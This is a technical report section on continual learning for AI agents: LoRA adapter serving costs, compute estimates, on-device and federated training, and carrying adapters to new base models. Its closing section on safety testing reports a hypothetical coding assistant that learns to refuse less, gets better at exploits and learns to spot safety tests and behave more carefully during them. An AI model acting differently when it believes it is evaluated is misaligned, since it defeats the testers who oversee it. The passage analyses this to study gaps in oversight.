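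*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) served up to 2,000 adapters on a single GPU. It keeps all of them in main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs. Running Llama-7B with rank-8 adapters, it handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a loss of about 5 per cent. Separate full copies of the model handled 2.04 requests per second with five versions and ran out of memory with 100. The loss stays small because each batch can include only a limited number of users, however many adapters are stored.

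*LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public deployment that ran 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, each with its own adapter, on one GPU for thousands of users. Many users shared each adapter, though. If every user has their own, each adapter sits unused for most of the day and has to be loaded again when its owner returns.

### Newer base models make adapters relatively expensive

By 2026, developers had made the base model cheaper to run by storing its weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This doesn't make the adapters cheaper. Their extra calculations are a chain of small GPU programs, each of which has to wait for the one before, and most of the cost is in the waiting. Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, measured how much one rank-64 adapter slowed down Qwen3-8B in vLLM, a widely used serving program, when it answered a single request:

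| Precision of the base model | Added time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16% |
| 8-bit | 26% |
| 4-bit | 43% |

Adding the adapter to the base model's weights doesn't solve the problem, because a low-precision format can hold only certain values. Suppose a weight is 0.10 and the next value the format can hold is 0.12. If fine-tuning adds 0.004, the result rounds back to 0.10 and the update is lost. A single day's experience is likely to produce small updates, which are the most easily lost this way.

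EpiLoRA hides most of the waiting by starting the adapter's first multiplication, by A, just before the large multiplication by W, and adding the adapter's contribution as the GPU writes out the large multiplication's result. For a single request on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, models of 8 to 9 billion weights took 12 to 24 per cent less time per token than with vLLM's fastest settings. The gain was smaller with 32 users who each had an adapter, with throughput rising by 5 to 9 per cent on seven of the nine combinations of GPU and model that Tran and Yu tested.

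Mixture-of-experts models cause a bigger problem. In each layer, these models have many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, is sparse in this way. An adapter for such a model usually contains a pair of thin matrices for every expert, including those that a given token doesn't use. Chen and colleagues compare the sizes at rank 64:

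| Base model | Experts per layer | Size of model | Size of one adapter | Adapters that fit in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 128 | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

An adapter for Qwen3 30B-A3B is a tenth of the size of the model, and a million adapters would take up about 6 petabytes. Using adapters instead of full models would cut storage by a factor of ten, compared with almost 500 in the example with 8 billion weights.

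When the adapters don't all fit in GPU memory, some requests have to wait. The InfiniLoRA paper tested Mixtral with 256 adapters on eight GPUs, with a target of starting 95 per cent of answers within a quarter of a second, not counting the time needed to read the prompt. With room for only a small share of the adapters, the slowest 5 per cent of requests waited hundreds of seconds. InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate GPUs. The machines that run the base model send intermediate results to these GPUs and keep calculating until the adapter's results come back. The system could handle about three times as many requests within the same time limits, though the paper gives 3.05 as an average in one place and as a maximum in another.

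### Changing adapters while they are in use

Adapters are also easier to replace. After each round of live training, Cursor has to send out changes to a model of about a terabyte. With an adapter, the trainer sends a file of tens of megabytes to a few gigabytes, and the base model stays in place. *MinT* (2026), a system meant for millions of fine-tuned models, exports every update as a numbered revision. It checks that the revision matches the base model already in the GPU's memory, then loads it. An operator can restore an earlier revision in the same way.

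EpiLoRA's reinforcement learning trainer runs on the same GPU as the serving program and sends it a new adapter after every training step. If the model generates its attempts with 8-bit weights and the trainer uses 16-bit weights, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the data is off-policy even without an update in between. Tran and Yu have the trainer use the server's 8-bit weights, which removes part of the difference and saves enough memory to train a model with 27 billion weights on one 48 GB GPU.

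A provider may not need extra GPUs for training, because it buys enough for its busiest hour and has spare capacity the rest of the time. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix used about 60 per cent of its capacity on average. The DeltaServe system uses spare capacity like this to train adapters. In the first half of a training step, the model reads an example, which is the same calculation as reading a user's prompt. The system therefore adds training examples to batches of user prompts whenever it predicts that users won't notice the delay. The second half, which computes the gradient, runs as a separate process that gives way to new requests.

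On Nutanix's records of real traffic, DeltaServe did 2.9 times as much training as LLMStation, an earlier system of the same kind, and met all its response-time targets, while LLMStation met 85 per cent. It also did about 40 per cent more training than a set-up with a separate GPU reserved for training. Tran and Yu tried a similar idea, serving other users from the copy of the model that their trainer was using, and concluded that it worked but wasn't worthwhile. The results may differ because DeltaServe trains on ready-made examples, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate new attempts, which competes directly with generating the answers that users are waiting for.

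### Why small updates will probably come first

These costs will probably push the first products sold as continual learning towards small updates. If a method changes at most 1% of the weights, the provider can still batch requests from different users, and can handle each user's adapter much like their stored context, as private data loaded alongside a shared model. Changing every weight for every user would mean giving up most of that batching, and few customers will want to pay the extra cost as long as adapters do nearly as well.

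Unfilled batches make separate models expensive to run, but a shared model that keeps training avoids this problem. Cursor can change all of Composer's weights and still fill its batches because every user gets the same new version. A private model with fully updated weights can also fill its batches if dozens of agents use it to work on one customer's problem. A large company might keep such a model busy during working hours, though it would still pay for the GPUs at night. These private models therefore make more economic sense for organisations than for individuals.

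### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is the most thorough test of whether adapters do nearly as well as full fine-tuning. The company has an interest in the answer because it sells Tinker, the training service that OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw can use. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on a large instruction-following dataset and a large reasoning dataset. They varied the adapters' rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. The search matters because adapters worked best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning.

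High-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. After that they kept learning, but they needed more training for each further improvement. Adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning when each update averaged over a very large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't fix this. That is a minor problem for a personal agent, which has few examples to average over.

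In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information each score provides. An attempt graded pass or fail provides at most about one bit, so a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights to store them in.

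Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight after long training. If that also holds for adapters, the example adapter's 16.8 million weights can store about 34 million bits. An agent that attempts 100 tasks a day, 16 times each, gets 1,600 bits a day from its scores and would take 57 years to fill the adapter. But when a model learns to predict text, each token can carry about one bit, so training on a million tokens a day would fill the adapter in 34 days.

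This second figure is a worst case, because it assumes that the model memorises every word of its working day, most of which isn't worth keeping. But it shows a limit that matters more for continual learning than for ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer can choose the rank to suit a fixed set of examples. An agent's experience keeps growing while its adapter stays the same size, so the operator eventually has to raise the rank, discard old lessons or leave facts in the notes. Self-distillation may reach the limit sooner than GRPO, because it gives feedback on every token.

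An adapter's performance and size also depend on which weights it changes. Adapters on only the attention matrices, where a model combines information from different tokens, did clearly worse than adapters on the other large matrices, even with the same number of weights. The 34 MB adapter in the example has the shape of an attention-only adapter. On Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter of the same rank that covers all the matrices has nearly three times as many weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the other large matrices belong to the experts, so the adapters that learn best also take up the most memory.

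A lower rank makes the adapter smaller. Thinking Machines Lab divided the rank by the number of experts active at a time, which is eight for Qwen3, so an adapter with a nominal rank of 64 would have rank 8 in each expert. On Qwen3 30B-A3B, this would shrink the adapter in the InfiniLoRA comparison from 6.18 GB to about 0.8 GB.

Later work mostly agrees on capacity. Baseten (2025), a company that runs models for others, fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning with 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above still matched it. *LoFT* (Tastan et al., 2026) reports that the gap to full fine-tuning narrows substantially when the optimizer treats the adapter's updates more like updates to all the weights. This implies that ordinary adapters do leave a gap on some tasks.

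The two methods can also produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found very different structures in the matrices that each method produces. An agent that updates every night builds each change on the last, so a difference that is harmless after one round of training could matter after several hundred. None of these capacity tests covered that many rounds.

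### A year of training for a million agents

When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model. It needs 2 more operations per weight to carry the gradient to the layer below, and in full fine-tuning another 2 to work out how the weight itself should change. Adapter training skips the last part for the base model's weights. For a matrix of N by N and an adapter of rank R, the number of multiply-and-add pairs per token is

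full fine-tuning: 3N²  
adapter: 2N² + 6NR

With N = 4,096 and R = 16, the second term adds only about 1 per cent, so adapter training takes roughly 4 operations per weight per token. If a million agents run on the model with 8 billion weights, and each trains once on a million tokens a day, a year of training takes

4 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ × 10⁶ × 365 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and training Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶. A year of small updates to a million people's agents would take over half as much computing as training GPT-4, and about a fortieth as much as training Grok 4. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the updates would need about 930 GPUs running all year and cost about $16 per agent.

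GRPO costs far more. Suppose that each task needs 16 attempts instead of one and that all attempts are equally long. The trainer now processes 16 times as many tokens, at 4 operations each. The agent would have made one of the attempts anyway, but it has to make the other 15 only for training, at 2 operations per token. For every token of useful work, the total per weight is

16 × 4 + 15 × 2 = 94 operations

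instead of 4. The year's total rises to 2.7 × 10²⁶, more than half of the estimate for Grok 4, and the price to about $380 per agent. That is more than a subscription at $20 a month brings in, and it leaves out the cost of setting up 16 copies of the environment for every task.

Methods that learn from a single attempt avoid most of this computation. Self-distillation needs an extra pass through the teacher model, which raises the 4 operations to about 6, plus any computation the judge needs. Experience replay, as in CLaaS, multiplies the training computation by the number of times the system reuses each example. Training during a task can also keep the user waiting. Agents using aTTT took 1.9 times as long as the same agents without training.

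Training one shared model on every user's tokens would take as many operations as training a separate model on each user's, but the developer of a shared model doesn't have to train on all of them. If a thousand agents run into the same unhelpful error message, a shared model can learn how to handle it from a few of their sessions, whereas separate models would each have to learn it.

### Training on the user's own device

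A phone or laptop has only one user, so a personal model doesn't sacrifice any batching across users. It takes no more computing resources to run than the standard model, and the user's data can stay on the device. The difficulty is training it within the device's memory and battery limits.

*MobileFineTuner* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that full training takes 16 GB of memory for every billion weights. A model with 3 billion weights would therefore need 48 GB, while phones in 2025 had between 4 and 16 GB. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained a model of that size on an iPhone 17 Pro using at most 4.1 GB of memory. They stored the base model in 4 bits, trained only an adapter of rank 8, and recalculated intermediate results instead of storing them. When they tried a model with 8 billion weights, the phone's operating system, which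 stops any app that uses more than about 6 GB, ended the training once examples reached 512 tokens.

The training data was one person's product reviews and ratings. Training on a history of 405 reviews took the phone 1.74 hours and used 47 per cent of a battery charge. Training on a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery when it was little more than half done. The phone heated up and slowed to about half its initial speed, with most of the slowdown coming within minutes, and pausing to let it cool only made the run longer. Training took about 0.011 seconds per token, so training on a million tokens a day would take about three hours each day.

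Some of the delay came from software built for running models, not training them. Apple's MLX library contained a fast routine for the backward half of a training step, but never used it, and the routine gave wrong results. Geyko and colleagues repaired it, which made training 1.47 times as fast and cut energy use by a third. Only one of ten other programs they examined had an equivalent routine.

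They also report that adapters trained on the phone improved personalisation as much as adapters trained on a server. They tested this on shorter histories of movie tags, typically 36 records, and training took about three minutes. Each personal adapter started from a model that had already learned the general task on a server from many users' records. In a separate test, this shared training raised accuracy on movie tags to 0.468, compared with 0.278 for the original model with a user's past records in its context.

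An assistant that trains overnight, as MetaClaw does, would be awkward to run on this phone because the operating system doesn't let apps use the GPU in the background. The user would have to leave the app open with the screen on until training finished.

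## Combining what separate agents learn, and moving it to a new base model

A model that trains on one person's phone learns nothing from other people's data. A provider can collect everyone's sessions and train on them together, as Cursor does, but many people would train on their own device to avoid having their sessions collected. Federated learning lets devices share what they have learned while the data stays on each device.

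Google researchers introduced the method: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a group of devices. Each device trains on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages the results, counting devices with more data more heavily. If device k has n_k examples and ends up with weights w_k, and N is the total number of examples, the new shared model is

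w = (n_1/N) w_1 + (n_2/N) w_2 + … + (n_K/N) w_K

Suppose one of the model's weights starts at 1.0. A phone with 300 examples moves it to 1.2, and a phone with 100 examples moves it to 0.8. Averaging the two in proportion to their number of examples gives 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.1, and both phones start the next round from there.

Sending updates takes longer than calculating them, so each device runs many training steps before sending an update. In McMahan and colleagues' tests, this took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging after every step.

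### Gboard: what left the phone

Google used federated learning in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which had over a billion installs by 2018 according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). A keyboard suits the method because users supply the training labels by typing the words the model is trying to predict. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's system and recommends federated learning where the data on devices is more relevant than the data on servers. Gboard was such a case, since its next-word model did better when trained on phones than on data Google had collected centrally.

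The typed text stayed on the phone. The phone uploaded a short-lived update to the weights, along with some performance statistics. But an update still carries information about the text, and one Gboard project relied on this. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) trained a model to spell words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. Engineers could then generate words from the model to find out what people were typing without seeing any messages. The paper warns that such a model can also memorise things it shouldn't. In *Two Models are Better than One* (2022), Suliman and Leith recovered typed words from updates like Gboard's.

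*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes two protections that Google added over several years. With secure aggregation, each phone masks its update with random numbers that cancel out in the total. If one phone adds 7 to its update and another subtracts 7 from its own, the server learns the sum of the two updates but neither update alone. Differential privacy limits how far any one phone can move the average and adds noise, so that the finished model would be almost the same without that phone's data. Zhang and colleagues also expected secure hardware on servers to play a larger role as models grew.

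Gboard shows that federated learning can work at a huge scale. It produced a shared continual model, not a separate one for each person. However, its word-prediction models are much smaller than an agent's model. With the 8-billion-weight model from the cost estimates, every device would have to upload 16 GB per round to share all its weights, or 34 MB to share an adapter. Most research on federated language models therefore averages adapters, which is harder than averaging whole models.

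### Why adapters don't average

An adapter's effect is the product BA. If the server averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiplies the results, as Gboard's formula suggests, it can erase what the agents learned, even when they all learned the same thing. For example, if each factor is a single number, one agent might have B = 1 and A = 1, and another B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the two agents have learned the same thing, but the averaged factors are both 0, and so is their product.

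With two agents, the product of the averages is

¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

whereas the server wants ½ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). *PreLort* (2026) traces the error to the mixed terms. In B₂A₁, the pattern that agent 1 looks for in the input triggers the change that agent 2 makes to the output, a combination that neither agent learned. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error and recommends averaging the products instead of the factors.

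Averaging the factors B and A separately causes little error if the agents start each round from the same adapter and don't move far from it. Suppose two agents start at B = A = 1, and one moves both factors to 1.1 while the other moves both to 0.9. Their products, 1.21 and 0.81, average 1.01, but the product of the averaged factors is 1, so the error is 0.01. If the moves are ten times as large, the factors are (2, 2) and (0, 0). The products then average 2, but the product of the averaged factors is still 1, so the error is a hundred times as large. In *CFLoRA*, Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026) likewise expect the error to grow with the number of local training steps and with the differences between users' data. Agents that combine their adapters every night would therefore lose little, while agents that have trained apart for six months could lose almost everything they learned.

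Ma, Fang and colleagues list several remedies, all of which give something up:

| What the server or the agents do | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keep A fixed for everyone and average only B | The adapter can learn less |
| Train A in one round and B in the next | The two factors can't adapt together within a round |
| Place all the adapters side by side as one large adapter | The rank grows with every agent |
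| Average the products and compress the result | Extra computing and an approximate answer |
| Add the error back into the base model | The base model changes every round |

Placing adapters side by side combines them exactly, but a thousand adapters of rank 16 would make one of rank 16,000. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can't have a rank above 4,096, so the provider might as well store the whole changed matrix.

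CFLoRA divides the work within each round. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 columns in B, each paired with a row in A. For each pair, the server tells every agent to train either the column or the row and freeze the other. This removes the mixed terms, so averaging the factors gives the exact answer, and both matrices still change in every round. However, each agent trains only half the adapter at a time. Ma, Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier federated methods on language tests with two small models.

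Even an exact average can lose what one agent has learned. If only one agent in a thousand has learned that a certain database needs a flag at start-up, averaging shrinks its change to a thousandth of its original size. Repeated rounds of averaging can correct this, because the agent keeps pushing in the same direction, but a provider that merges finished models only once has no later rounds to correct it. Adding the changes together would keep each lesson at full strength, though it would also add up their side effects.

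### Accuracy compared with pooled data

*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) compares centralized and federated training of adapters for an image classifier, with the same model and privacy noise in both. Standard adapter training reached 76.1 per cent accuracy with all the data in one place and 45.4 per cent when federated. The paper's improved method reached 77.3 and 56.6 per cent, which narrows the gap from 31 points to 21. The loss is large, but it comes from a small image model under a strict privacy setting, so it doesn't show how much a federated language agent would lose without the noise.

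Part of the loss can come from using adapters. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that federated adapters can fall well short of federated full fine-tuning when users' data differ. The base model also seems to matter. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which trained models that control robots, adapters matched full fine-tuning on a model with 3.2 billion weights but trailed it by 20 points on a model with 0.45 billion. The same researchers also tried federating only part of the model and keeping the rest private. The shared part alone scored zero in every set-up, so it would have been no use to a new user as a starting point.

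Combining what agents learn helps when their work is related. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on medical exam questions from different countries. An adapter trained on English questions alone raised accuracy on Chinese ones by 5.2 per cent and on Indian ones by 3.8 per cent. A federated adapter scored more evenly across datasets than the best single-source adapter, and higher on the weakest one.

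When agents' data differ sharply, merging their adapters can work worse than keeping them separate. *Breaking the Structural Identity* (2026) gave two clients very different mixes of language-classification examples, and the merged adapter consistently did worse than the ones each client had trained alone. But a client could come close to the results of full local training by taking the directions of the other's adapter and training only how strongly to apply each one. So two agents may be able to share these directions even when they need to apply them in different amounts.

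### Users who want opposite things

Suppose one company requires a comment above every function and another forbids them. When developers choose between commented and uncommented versions of the same code, those at the first company pick the commented one 90 per cent of the time, and those at the second pick it 10 per cent of the time. A model that learns equally from both will estimate a preference of 50 per cent, which is wrong for both companies, and more data will only narrow the estimate around that figure.

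*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) distinguishes conflicting preferences from ordinary differences in data. Two hospitals may see different patients but agree on the right diagnosis, so a shared model can serve both. But users with opposed preferences give opposite labels to the same pair of answers. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) cites an earlier system, FedRLHF, whose shared model got worse as users' preferences diverged. Pooling the data on one server wouldn't by itself resolve the conflict between users' labels.

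One remedy is to group users with similar preferences and train a model for each group. Another is to split the model into a shared part that keeps learning and a separate part for each user. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026), the devices jointly update the base model, and each keeps its own adapter private. The base learns the preferences most users share, and the adapters learn the rest. Keeping the adapters private also keeps sensitive records of users' preferences off the server. However, the devices have to send changes to the whole base model, which adapters were supposed to avoid.

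Keeping each user's preferences entirely separate also makes them harder to infer. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) tried to infer what each user wants from their own choices. A central model can do this by comparing a user with thousands of others, but a single device sees only its own user's few choices. Its estimate often collapses into one that contains no information about that user.

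### An adapter fits one base model

Everything so far assumes that the agents share a base model. When the developer replaces that model, their adapters stop working, often completely. Suppose an adapter reads the first number in the model's internal description of a text, and in the old model that number was high when the text concerned failing tests. In the new model the first number might relate to spelling, so the adapter would respond to the wrong texts.

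Often an adapter won't even load on a new base model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B. The new model has 24 layers instead of 28, three-quarters of its attention layers work differently, and its vocabulary has grown from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. Such changes are frequent, and Apple replaced the model on its devices at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

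If only the base model's weights change, the adapter still loads but works less well. Chen, Ni and colleagues moved personal adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later version of the same model. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 18 of the 19 users were worse off. *ReLoRA* (2026) also reports worse performance when an old adapter is attached to several updated versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Some researchers try to translate the adapter itself. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this between different language models with no data and no training. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter from the start to patterns that related base models share, and demonstrates this on image generators. Chen, Ni and colleagues tested another published method, LoRASuite, on an upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The new model got 8.9 per cent of answers right with the translated adapter and 26.3 per cent with no adapter. The released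 code didn't support these models, so the researchers wrote their own version, which may account for some of the failure.

### Copying the old model's answers

Heirloom transfers an adapter's behaviour to a new base model without transferring its weights. Its main test used adapters for 19 people, each trained to predict which one of 15 tags, such as "dark comedy" or "violence", that person would give a film. Each person had labelled between 92 and 251 films.

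When the base model is upgraded, the phone runs the old personal model on stored film descriptions and saves the probability it assigns to each tag. For one film, these might be 0.6 for "dark comedy", 0.3 for "violence" and small numbers for the rest. The phone then unloads the old model, loads the new one and trains a fresh adapter to give the same probabilities. The models' different vocabularies don't matter, because only the probabilities for the 15 tags have to match. This process doesn't use the user's original tags, so the phone can delete them once the first adapter has learned from them.

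The table shows accuracy in per cent. The general adapter comes from the phone's maker and has learned the task from other people's tags.

| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model, general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| The same with eight of the user's tagged films in the context | 39.4 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
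| New model, retrained on the user's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| New model, trained on the old model's answers | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |

Without personal training, the newer model lost 12 to 15 points of accuracy. Training it to copy the old model's answers recovered all or nearly all of that loss. When the phone had kept no descriptions and the new model generated 512 of its own, the loss was only 1.3 to 2.2 points. When the old model acted as teacher without its personal adapter, accuracy ended 10.6 to 15 points below the starting level, so the recovery depended on the user's preferences.

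The method also copies the old model's mistakes. The new model got wrong 13 to 15 per cent of the questions the old model had answered correctly, compared with 15 to 21 per cent after retraining on the original tags, but retraining corrected more of the old errors. Retraining also worked better for nine of the ten users when the model had to write news headlines in a user's style. A headline gives the new model only one example of what the old model would write, without any information about the alternatives.

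On a OnePlus 15 phone, the move to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used a fifth of a battery charge, which makes it practical to run overnight. Retraining on the tags took about 10 minutes. These results cover only one move. An agent that changes base model twice a year would soon be copying from a model that was itself a copy, and Chen, Ni and colleagues leave successive upgrades to later work. Choosing one of 15 tags is also much simpler than working through a hundred-step task.

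### Retraining from saved experience

Retraining did best in most of these tests, but it requires the user to have kept the data. For an agent, that means saving its sessions and the corrections and test results that went with them. In July 2026 Letta, which makes software for agents with a lasting memory, released Trajectory, a package that puts sessions from Claude Code, Codex and other tools into one format.

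The computing for simple training is affordable. At the earlier estimate of $16 per agent per year, repeating a year's training on a new base model of the same size costs another $16. If the base changed seven times in a year and the agent retrained on all its experience so far each time, it would process a total of 196 weeks of experience, at a cost of about $60. GRPO would cost more than twenty times as much.

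A harder problem is that a better base model trained to imitate the old model's sessions may pick up its habits, such as editing a file five times to get it right. It is safer to save each task with the test that checks it, and let the new model make its own attempts. But few workplaces can rerun old tasks, because the repository has changed and the people involved have moved to other work.

An old adapter might also serve as a starting point for training on a new model. *GRAFT* (2026) takes an ordinary adapter from one model and continues training it on another with new data. Starting from the old adapter didn't help in Chen, Ni and colleagues' tests. On the Qwen3-4B refresh, where the old adapter fitted exactly, retraining did a point worse when it started from the old adapter than from the general one, and Heirloom's own method did 5.1 points worse.

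### Keeping lessons as text

Letta argues in *Continual Learning in Token Space* (December 2025) that agents should keep what they learn as text, which any model can read. If the learning is in the weights, it says, "if you want to upgrade to the next frontier model, you lose everything learned". Heirloom shows that this claim is too strong, since a phone can transfer most of a user's preferences to a new model. But Heirloom needs the old model, a training run and a separate procedure for each kind of task, while a text file only has to be copied. The banking agents that did better with rules written by a different model are some evidence that notes remain useful when the model changes.

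Text also avoids the problem with averaging, because two agents' notes can sit in one file without weakening each other. If one agent writes that the database starts automatically and another writes that it doesn't, a person can see the contradiction and settle it, whereas averaging two adapters would blend the conflicting lessons without revealing the conflict.

Even a file that moves perfectly to a new model is little help if the model can't get much out of it, as Heirloom's results show. With eight of the user's tagged films in the context, the new models were still 6 to 15 points below the old personal ones. But the films were raw examples rather than written lessons, and the models were small. Chen, Ni and colleagues mention earlier work in which larger models did better with retrieved examples than with training for each user.

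Notes also depend on the model that writes them. Letta said in June 2026 that language models "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks", so an agent's memory can get worse over a long deployment. Training can also make notes dependent on an adapter. In the Apple study, agents that had learned through both notes and an adapter did worse when they lost either one, so copying just the notes to a new base model would preserve only part of what they could do. Letta sells text memory, but it expects agents eventually to train on their own notes because long contexts are expensive. The notes would then be the lasting record, and each new base model could be trained on them.

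### How fast the base improves

An alternative to all this effort is to wait for a better model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. GPT-4 led it for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by the end of June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times and the median leader had lasted about seven weeks. Few users need to switch models that often, because the lead passes between companies and each improvement is small. But if an agent takes two months to become clearly better at general work, it may by then be competing with a model that didn't exist when it started.

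Separately trained agents usually start behind the best closed models, because their owners need the weights to fine-tune them and so have to use open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that lag holds, an agent that starts on the best open model and stays on it for a year will end up 16 months behind the best closed models in everything its own training hasn't improved. Most people would start further behind, since the best open models are too large for them to run.

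Specialisation gives an agent less of an advantage over new general models than one might expect. *BC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a programming language used only in one kind of business software. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and fixed 5.3 percentage points more of the bugs. When a task counted as solved only if the model succeeded in all five runs, the gain was 11.9 points. A company that had spent those ten weeks training its own agent to write the language would have needed a similar improvement to keep up with the new model.

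However, a newer model sometimes performs worse than its predecessor. *AutoLab* (2026) compared four models with their successors on 36 long research and engineering tasks. Three, including Kimi K2.5, improved modestly. The fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 0.09 lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus on a scale from 0 to 1, with near-zero results in several categories. Before moving an agent, its owner should therefore test the new base model on the agent's own tasks, even if the new model's public scores are higher.

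### What a better base replaces

In six months, the coding agent described at the beginning might have learned to find common Python bugs faster and to stop repeating failed commands. It might also have learned that the tests need a local database and that one reviewer rejects any function longer than a screen.

A better base model will probably make the first two lessons, general debugging skill and the habit of not repeating commands, worthless. Every model developer works on general debugging, with far more data than one company has. The habit of not repeating commands corrected a weakness in the old model that the new one may not share. Lessons of this kind can also do harm, whether they are stored in notes or in an adapter. An instruction to split every change into tiny steps, which might have helped a weak model avoid errors, would only slow a strong one down.

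The lessons about the database and the reviewer are different because public training data doesn't contain them. A stronger model still has to find out why the tests fail, though it may do so sooner, and it can't guess the reviewer's rule before breaking it. These lessons are also the easiest to move, since each fits in a sentence. They can go out of date for local reasons, such as a new reviewer, but a new base model doesn't affect them.

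That leaves preferences that nobody has put into words, such as a person's sense of what makes a film a dark comedy. Heirloom's users lost these when the base model changed, and a few examples in the context didn't restore them. An adapter can help most with these preferences after an upgrade, and they give the owner the strongest reason to keep the old model until the new one has learned from it.

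## Testing and securing models that keep changing

Every update to an agent's weights produces an untested model, whether the update adds a day's experience or transfers old preferences to a new base model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current safety testing and the regulation that relies on it assume that the model stays the same.

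### Testing one version and using another

Under central release, users get the same weights that the testers examined. A government institute's report on how far a model could help someone build a biological weapon therefore stays valid until the next version. If the model keeps learning in use, the report soon no longer describes the model people are running.

The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes all its tests, then becomes less safe over six months of learning from its users, without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so training on user satisfaction teaches it to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more carefully during them than elsewhere.

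The argument is strongest for a system that updates with no check between updates. Cursor's live training is closer to a rapid series of central releases, because each checkpoint has to pass regression tests before users get it. But slower tests, such as those in which experts spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, can't be repeated every five hours. A developer who updates this often therefore has thorough test results only for older checkpoints. The Oxford essay concedes that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and may still be far off.

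The essay compares removing a harmful lesson from the weights to brain surgery, whereas an operator can just delete a harmful document. This is too pessimistic about adapters. An operator can delete an adapter too, although the agent then loses everything else stored in it.

### Ten bad updates a night

Suppose a million agents each update their own weights every night, one update in a thousand is harmful, and tests catch 99 per cent of the harmful ones. Of the 1,000 harmful updates each night, 10 get through. If each takes a month to notice, about 300 people are using a harmful model at any time.

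The same odds for one shared model give a very different pattern but the same average:

| | A million separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per night | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Harmful updates released | 10 per night | 1 in about 274 years |
| Users who get each one | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Average number of users who get one, per night | 10 | 10 |

So the number of updates alone doesn't make separate models more dangerous to the average user. But each update to a shared model can be tested more carefully. Its developer can spend as much on testing one update as the operator of separate models spends on a million, and will probably catch more faults. A million people using a shared model will also notice a fault sooner than one person will notice a fault in their own model.

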